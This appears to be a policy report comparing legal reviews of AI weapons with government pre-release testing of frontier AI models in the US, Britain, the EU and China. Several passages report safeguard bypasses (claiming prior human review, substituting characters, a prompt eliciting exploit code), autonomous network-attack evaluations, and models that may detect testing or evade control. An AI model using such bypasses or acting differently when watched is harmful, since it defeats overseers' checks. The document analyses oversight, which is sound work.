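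Scale AI has already built one such benchmark with CSIS, on foreign policy crises. Several well-known language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. A legal reviewer would want to know about this difference in a planning tool, and a general accuracy score would not show it. Scale AI presumably benefits from growth in military testing, but the result suggests that tests for a particular use reveal behavior that general tests miss.

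U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require DOT&E to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including its reliability, its security and how well people and machines work together. Foreign reviewers and outside experts could then see which tests an American weapon had to pass, even if the results stayed secret. The Senate committee's bill would give DOT&E further duties. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and new testing rules will achieve little without people to run the tests.

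So far governments have mostly changed procedures. The American requirements for approvals and reports to Congress are in force, and Australia has committed in writing to life-cycle review. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States submitted a joint list of good practices to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. The benchmarks, legal red teams and public testing standards remain proposals. No government seems to have published a review of an AI weapon as detailed as Parks's memorandum on the shotgun, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers now ask for different evidence or have ever rejected such a weapon.

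### What national reviews cannot settle

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some are concerned about accountability and the risk of accidents, which a reviewer can at least partly examine. Others object to letting a machine decide to kill, however accurate it is. Buchan points out that Article 36 requires a legal assessment but not an ethical one, so a reviewer who shared that objection might still have to approve the weapon.

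The Martens clause, which refers to humanity and public conscience, might offer a way round this. Buchan accepts that the clause would strongly constrain weapons that choose human targets if it set a separate legal standard. But Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The United States also denies that the clause prohibits any particular weapon. A reviewer who followed the ICRC's guide would give the clause more weight, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

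The US government opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Reviewers could test that claim for a particular weapon, but their answer would bind only their own state, as with cluster munitions. Goussac and Liivoja strongly support legal reviews but agree that reviews cannot replace international rules. They see reviews as a way for each state to apply whatever rules governments adopt, especially while states have no system for verifying one another's military AI. Buchan thinks a change in a state's obligations requires a new review, so if governments agreed on a treaty, each party would have to re-examine the AI weapons it already had.

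## How governments test frontier AI, and with what staff and access

Government testers of frontier AI have to produce most of their test results themselves, using a model that its developer has agreed to share, whereas a lawyer who reviews a weapon reads results that other people produced. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Its British counterpart, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

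### From agreement to findings

Neither CAISI nor AISI can demand a model from its developer, so a pre-deployment test begins with an agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

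The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and CAISI often receives versions with these reduced or removed. This helps testers measure the model's skill, because when a model with safeguards fails a test, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing to use it. But the public will get the model with its safeguards on, so a full assessment also has to include attempts to get past them.

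CAISI can run tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may join through the TRAINS Taskforce. This is presumably useful for questions about weapons, where the correct answer may be secret.

Neither body seems to publish how long it gets to test a model. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists "quick-turnaround" evaluations among the things one team builds, which suggests the time may be short. Developers have a commercial reason to limit how long testing delays a release, and results that arrive after the release can no longer inform it.

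At the end of September 2026, CAISI had six teams. The cyber team measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and the chemical and biological team tests abilities such as designing biological molecules. A third team studies the security of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), including whether an outsider could hijack one. The other three assess general abilities, study how people use AI at work, and manage relations with developers. AISI also tests for cyber misuse, and studies whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them.

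Testers report what they find to the developer, who decides what to do about it. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Developers publish some of these findings in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work. That may be right, but findings from CAISI's classified tests could not appear in a public document. A listed vulnerability also shows only that the developer received the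 finding, not that it fixed the flaw.

Testers can also miss harms outside the areas they choose to examine. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. It is unclear whether AISI had tested Grok, and none of the research areas AISI gives as examples deals directly with such images. Weapons reviewers had a similar problem with cluster munitions.

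### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

One of the best-documented assessments of 2026 is AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the model before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI described the design and results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

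The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They gave Mythos Preview about five attempts at each of the harder challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

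These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

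Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck on ordinary office computer systems before it reached the industrial ones.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated networks had no security staff fighting back and lacked common defensive tools. The tests also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

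A weapons reviewer with a similar result could have approved the weapon with conditions. AISI instead gave its practical advice to the possible victims, telling organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs.

A result of three successes in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress in the failed attempts. But a single success shows that the model can complete the attack, which may be what a government most needs to know.

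A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. About a month after the first test, AISI tried a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six. The result on "The Last Ones" alone would be weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as three versus six successes in ten attempts would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

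Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. In July 2026 AISI advised readers to always consider the computing budget when interpreting cyber results, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that spends little on testing could therefore clear a model that can do much more for a well-funded criminal or foreign intelligence service than it did in the tests.

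### How quickly tests become too easy

Weapons reviewers still ask the legal questions that W. Hays Parks applied to the American combat shotgun in 1997, but AI testers have to keep replacing their tests. In April 2026 AISI said that undefended networks would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. By mid-May Anthropic's model had completed both of AISI's simulated networks. AISI plans to build harder ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

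The speed of progress also surprised the testers. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. At the revised rate, ability multiplies by almost six in a year instead of 2.8. A testing body that planned its new simulations around the eight-month estimate would have run out of useful tests early.

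A test result can become outdated when a developer releases a new version of the model. The second version of Mythos Preview arrived about a month after the first and could do things that the first apparently could not. A weapons reviewer would treat a comparable change to a weapon as material and review the weapon again. AISI tested the new version, but a smaller body might have had to choose between testing it and examining another company's model.

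### Staff, money and computing

AISI publishes more about its resources than CAISI does. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of government computing. Other researchers use the same machines, so the £1.5 billion is not AISI's own budget.

Congress provided CAISI with up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to the official statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. NIST calls CAISI's teams small but gives no headcount.

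| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | Up to $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | No official figure; Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Computing | No figure found | Priority access to over £1.5 billion worth |
| Assessments | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 |

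Press comparisons of the two budgets vary because they count different things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, without the loan. Transformer includes the loan and gets a ratio of almost six to one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares CAISI's $10 million for one year with £360 million for AISI. The AISI figure looks like a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at the current rate of spending.

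The numbers of assessments are not comparable either. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That total includes both pre-deployment and post-release assessments, and NIST did not say how many were of each kind. DSIT counts models, and one model can have several evaluations, so the figures do not show that CAISI has done more.

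AISI has tested an average of roughly one model a month since 2023, while Sweden's delegation reviewed two or three weapons a year. AISI's staff also research safety methods, so these figures do not show how many people work on each test.

A rough calculation shows how CAISI's budget might limit its tests. Ten attempts of 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, that costs $10,000, which CAISI could easily afford. Matching an attacker willing to spend a hundred times as much would cost $1 million. Repeating that larger test for one new model a month would cost $12 million a year, more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work. Real prices differ, and developers may let testers use their models for free, but a small budget pushes testers towards the cheap evaluations that AISI warns about.

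Both governments plan to spend more. In October 2026, the British finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)), almost two years of its current funding. In June, the US House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits later spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

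Staffing and leadership may be more urgent problems for CAISI than money. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. Obernolte also proposed lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, but withdrew that amendment too. The White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running CAISI as well. AISI has also changed leaders. Its interim director in mid-2026 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.

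Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Star. The European Union's AI Office differs because it enforces a law on AI, so its staff do regulatory work as well as technical assessments.

### Why a few lawyers can be enough for weapons

Britain could review a major military's equipment with three lawyers because procurement teams, scientists and engineers did the technical work. The number of reviewers therefore understates the staff a state needs to find out whether a weapon is lawful.

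AI testers can't rely on others to the same extent as weapons reviewers. Developers' own pre-release tests are a useful starting point, but their testers work for the seller, whereas a military test agency works for the buyer, whose troops will suffer if the weapon performs badly. Hardly any government has an established agency for testing AI, so AISI and CAISI have to build the test environments, run the tests and interpret the results themselves.

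Weapons reviewers also benefit when a missing review can hold up a purchase, because officials who want the weapon then have a reason to send in the file. AI testers get their access from voluntary agreements. If a developer delivered a model late or withheld technical details, the testers could complain but could not hold up a purchase in response.

Weapons reviews and AI testing also differ in where their experts come from. Armed forces already employ doctors and ballistics engineers whom a reviewing lawyer can consult. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. As with Sweden's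 delegation, it is hard to see where else the experts would come from, but a tester who may want to return to industry has a reason to avoid displeasing a potential employer.

Like a weapons reviewer, CAISI can bring in experts from across the government, so its own headcount understates how many it can use. Some members of Congress want to go further and move it to another department. The Department of Energy, for instance, has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and they may be busiest just when a developer delivers a new model. AISI employs more than 100 technical people even though it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

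A small team can run an AI testing programme only if it limits what it examines. A few experts could check a developer's test plan, repeat a sample of its results and look closely at one or two dangers. This would be worth doing, but it would be closer to an audit than an independent assessment, and a government that can do no more should describe it that way.

Weapons reviews also show that imposing a duty on states doesn't ensure they set up a body to carry it out. Most states bound by Article 36 are not known to conduct reviews. For AI, the more worrying gap is in the United States. It is home to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but its government tester is much smaller than the other main one, Britain's AISI. AISI now does much of the government testing of those companies' models, though it has no authority over the companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and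 AI, a research group, told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what AISI does, given that "these are our frontier labs".

### Legal rules and estimates of risk

With more staff, testers could take better measurements, but they would still not know how much danger to accept. A weapons reviewer can at least apply a rule that the state has already accepted, even if applying it takes judgement.

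AI testers usually have no such rule. They have to estimate how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm, and the test covers only part of that estimate. Suppose 1,000 people each use a model like Mythos Preview to try to take over a poorly defended network they can already access. At the measured success rate of 30%, they would take over 300 networks. Because that rate comes from a small number of test attempts, the true figure could be anywhere between about 70 and 650.

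The developer's safeguards would make an even bigger difference. About three networks would fall if the safeguards blocked 99% of these attempts, and about 150 if they blocked half. The figure of 1,000 attackers is also invented. A real estimate would need evidence about who would try, what damage they would do, and how many flaws defenders would fix by using the same model, and the simulated network provides evidence on only one of these points.

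The strength of the safeguards is especially hard to establish. AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Unlike a shell or a rifle, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

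Even if the testers arrived at a reliable estimate of 150 networks, they would still need to know whether 150 was too many. Cheaper security testing for every hospital and bank might or might not justify that much harm, and an expert in software flaws has no special authority to decide. AI testers who recommend against a release without an agreed threshold are making a political judgement, and a developer can reasonably ask why its model was judged more strictly than a competitor's.

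Weapons lawyers also have no agreed number for superfluous injury, but they can compare a new weapon with those covered by earlier opinions and decades of state practice. AI testers could build a similar body of cases if they recorded their findings before each release and then checked what happened afterwards. Wrong predictions would be especially useful because they would show which tests exaggerate or understate the danger.

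### Pooled tests and outside evaluators

Governments could get more from their testers by sharing the work. CAISI and AISI have already agreed to share research and model testing. AISI has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so smaller institutes do not have to write their own.

Pooling results makes small samples less of a problem. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at one institute, the plausible range for its true success rate is 7–65%. If five institutes each gave it ten attempts and it succeeded in 15 of the 50, the range would shrink to about 18–45%. One institute could get the same result by running all 50 attempts itself, but it would have to pay for them all. Dividing the subjects, with one institute testing cyber attacks and another biology, would save more because specialists are scarcer than computing time.

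A developer that trusts one government with an unreleased model, perhaps without safeguards, may not want to trust six, and each additional copy or login gives thieves another way to steal the model. Institutes that rely on the same test could also all miss the same thing. AISI's simulated network in April 2026 had no active defenders, so if every country had relied on it, none would have learned how Mythos Preview performed against them. Some duplication is therefore useful, as long as the second institute designs its own test.

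Outside evaluators could add capacity. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. The partnership gives CAISI a new test without hiring another team of chemists, but CAISI still needs someone who can tell whether the questions measure danger or only textbook knowledge.

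Who pays the evaluator also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected. This is overstated, given the work of AISI and CAISI, but the concern is sound, because an assessor who depends on developers for contracts may lose the next one by being strict. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them, which would make them less dependent on developers. The clearinghouse would itself need funding, and if the money came from a levy on developers, they would probably want a say in how it worked.

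A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would instead have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, which is sensible because a licensing body needs staff who can recognise a bad audit. None of CAISI's teams were hiring in September, so it would struggle to supervise a new industry of auditors while also testing models itself.

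## Who can stop the release of an AI model

A defence ministry can keep a weapon out of service by not buying it, but a government needs a law, a contract or the developer's consent to stop a private company from releasing an AI model.

Contracts give a government little power over a release because developers have other customers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The designation put Anthropic's defence business at risk, but the company still released two new models on 9 June. Because a developer can withdraw its consent, a government needs a law to stop releases reliably.

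| | Must developers submit a model before release? | Power to restrict or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Export controls, used in June 2026 on disputed legal grounds |
| United Kingdom | No | AISI has none |
| European Union | No, but they must notify the Commission of the largest models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | The regulator can keep an unfiled service off the market |

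### Voluntary review in the United States

CAISI tests models under agreements that developers can leave. Transformer points out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a larger budget alone might not give it the authority to do its job.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary process. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners",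 which the government helps choose. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. Because the threshold is based on cyber abilities, a model dangerous only in biology might not be covered.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, taking part might be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

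CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August and still had not published it in September. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. That seems right, because smaller developers cannot prepare for thresholds they have not seen.

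### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government showed within days of the order that it could get a model withdrawn without a licensing system. In June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

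Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

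Commerce has long had the power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. It has regularly done so for sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal steps. Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered only model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code. It also treated remote access to the model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that many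 legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

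The two sides disagree about how dangerous the technique was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could.

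Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. A coalition of leading security experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government did not publish its order or its evidence. Based on what is public, Anthropic has the better case, and the government made it withdraw a model over something people could already do with older ones.

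CAISI's part in the decision is unclear. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's account of its examiner's opinion, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Commerce acted, and it is hard to see how its tests could have justified the order. The tests may have helped to end the order. Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

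### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of customers first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June.

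OpenAI called this step voluntary but said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who said Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

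The official described the executive order correctly. But a request was hard for OpenAI to refuse, because Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 only days earlier and the company had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight.

This is the clearest case so far of a release waiting for a government test. Nobody has published what CAISI found in those 13 days, or whether OpenAI changed the model in response. The testing may have uncovered a serious problem, or it may only have given officials time to agree among themselves.

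Testing has led to changes in other models without delaying their release. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that people could get past safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. Fixes like these probably improve safety more than a short delay would, though they attract much less attention.

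### Powers in Britain, the European Union and China

AISI cannot stop a release, and in September 2026 it also lost early access to an important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the policy existed "because they're American companies". AISI could not legally demand access, since its access had always been voluntary.

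The European Union has the most explicit legal powers of the four, under its AI Act of 2024. Developers do not need approval to release a general-purpose model, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training normally ends well before release, so the Commission should hear of such a model while it is still private.

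The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses to comply, or denies access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act delayed these fines until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them.

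China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) stresses that this system is closely tied to control of information, whereas the American tests focus on security.

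That difference in purpose may explain the case of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late July. A joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI, quoted in an August letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026), found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". If Moonshot completed the Chinese process, the assessment either missed this weakness or did not test for it. The case also shows the limits of American and British testing, because neither government had any say over the release.

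### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

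- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim covers models that misbehave on their own, a danger the June order on Fable 5 did not address.

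The Accord does not let auditors or officials stop a release. It sets no deadline for the audits, so a company could keep every promise in it and still release a model that no auditor had examined. The companies will choose their own auditors. Microsoft is not among the six companies, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord legally binding.

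The board committee may be its most useful part. A board can stop a release without any new law, and directors who had received an audit that found a problem would find it harder to claim later that they had not known about it.

### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have so far shown more interest in funding and organising tests than in letting the testers block a model. The bill the House science committee approved in June would mainly increase CAISI's budget. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, developers would have to hire licensed auditors but could ignore their recommendations.

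A third proposal, which Anthropic had circulated privately, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

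The best argument for involving a court is what happened in June, when the Commerce Department shut down a product by private letter within three days of its release and never published its evidence. A judge would have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing, and Anthropic could have answered. Anthropic's experience presumably influenced the draft, but a company with a worse safety record would deserve the same chance to reply.

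Requiring a catastrophe to be "imminent" could allow dangerous models to be released. If testers estimated a 5% chance that a model would contribute to 10,000 deaths within a year of its release, the expected toll would be 500 deaths. Most people would think that worth a delay, but a judge could reasonably find that no catastrophe was imminent. Evidence of harm is also weakest before release, when blocking a model is easiest. Cluster munitions would have passed an imminence test for decades, because the danger to civilians built up slowly.

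Congress could require less evidence for a short delay than for a long one. For example, the law could let the government pause a release for 30 days if a test found a specific danger, but require it to persuade a court before extending the pause. The developer would lose some sales, but officials could not keep a model off the market indefinitely on weak evidence.

Critics of pre-release review worry most about speed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take a few days or weeks. Carvao, who reports both views, thinks Congress should define which models need testing, set time limits and give developers a right of appeal.

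The delays in June and July lasted 19 and 13 days, which Krishna might have accepted. They were damaging because nobody could predict them. Anthropic said that applying the standard behind the order on its models to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Companies could plan for a fixed 30-day review much more easily than for a standard they learned of only after failing it.

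### How independent the testing bodies are

The table below rates AI testers on the four kinds of independence. It replaces the buyer with any part of government that uses the models or promotes the industry. The ratings are judgements.

| | From users and promoters in government | From its parent department | From developers | From political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
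| AISI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| EU AI Office | Partial | Weak | Stronger, because the law compels access | Stronger against national governments than against commissioners |

CAISI has the least protection. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to help American business. When Lutnick renamed CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An office that must both evaluate American AI and help it advance will find it awkward to report that a leading American model is unsafe.

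The White House also intervenes directly. It removed a director after four days, and CAISI staff were more recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Administration officials had earlier told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Elected leaders can reasonably decide what to do about a dangerous model, but the same people can also influence what the testers find and whether the findings become public.

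Officials who want to use a model may also help decide whether it is released. The NSA director determines which models the June order covers, and the NSA, as a spy agency, may have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. This could make the NSA a well-informed judge of the danger, but it could also give the agency a reason to keep a model from the public while using it.

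CAISI is only partly independent of developers, because they supply the models and much of the help in testing them. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and give them computing power for tests. The offer is valuable because CAISI's budget is small. But if a tester cannot afford to run a large test without the developer's computers, the developer has some influence over which tests happen.

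AISI is part of a department that also wants British technology companies to grow. Most of the models it tests are American, so a bad result would rarely embarrass a British company, which probably makes it easier for AISI to be candid. But its access now depends on the White House as well as the developers.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also funds and promotes European AI. The office's main advantage is that a developer cannot lawfully respond to an unwelcome finding by refusing to supply its next model. But the commissioners who oversee the office could still decline to act against a European company they wanted to help, or against an American one if they feared a trade dispute.

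### Findings that developers would have to answer

Sweden's weapons review delegation has no veto, but officials who ignore it have to act against a recorded decision. AI testers could have similar influence, but so far nobody is required to respond to their findings.

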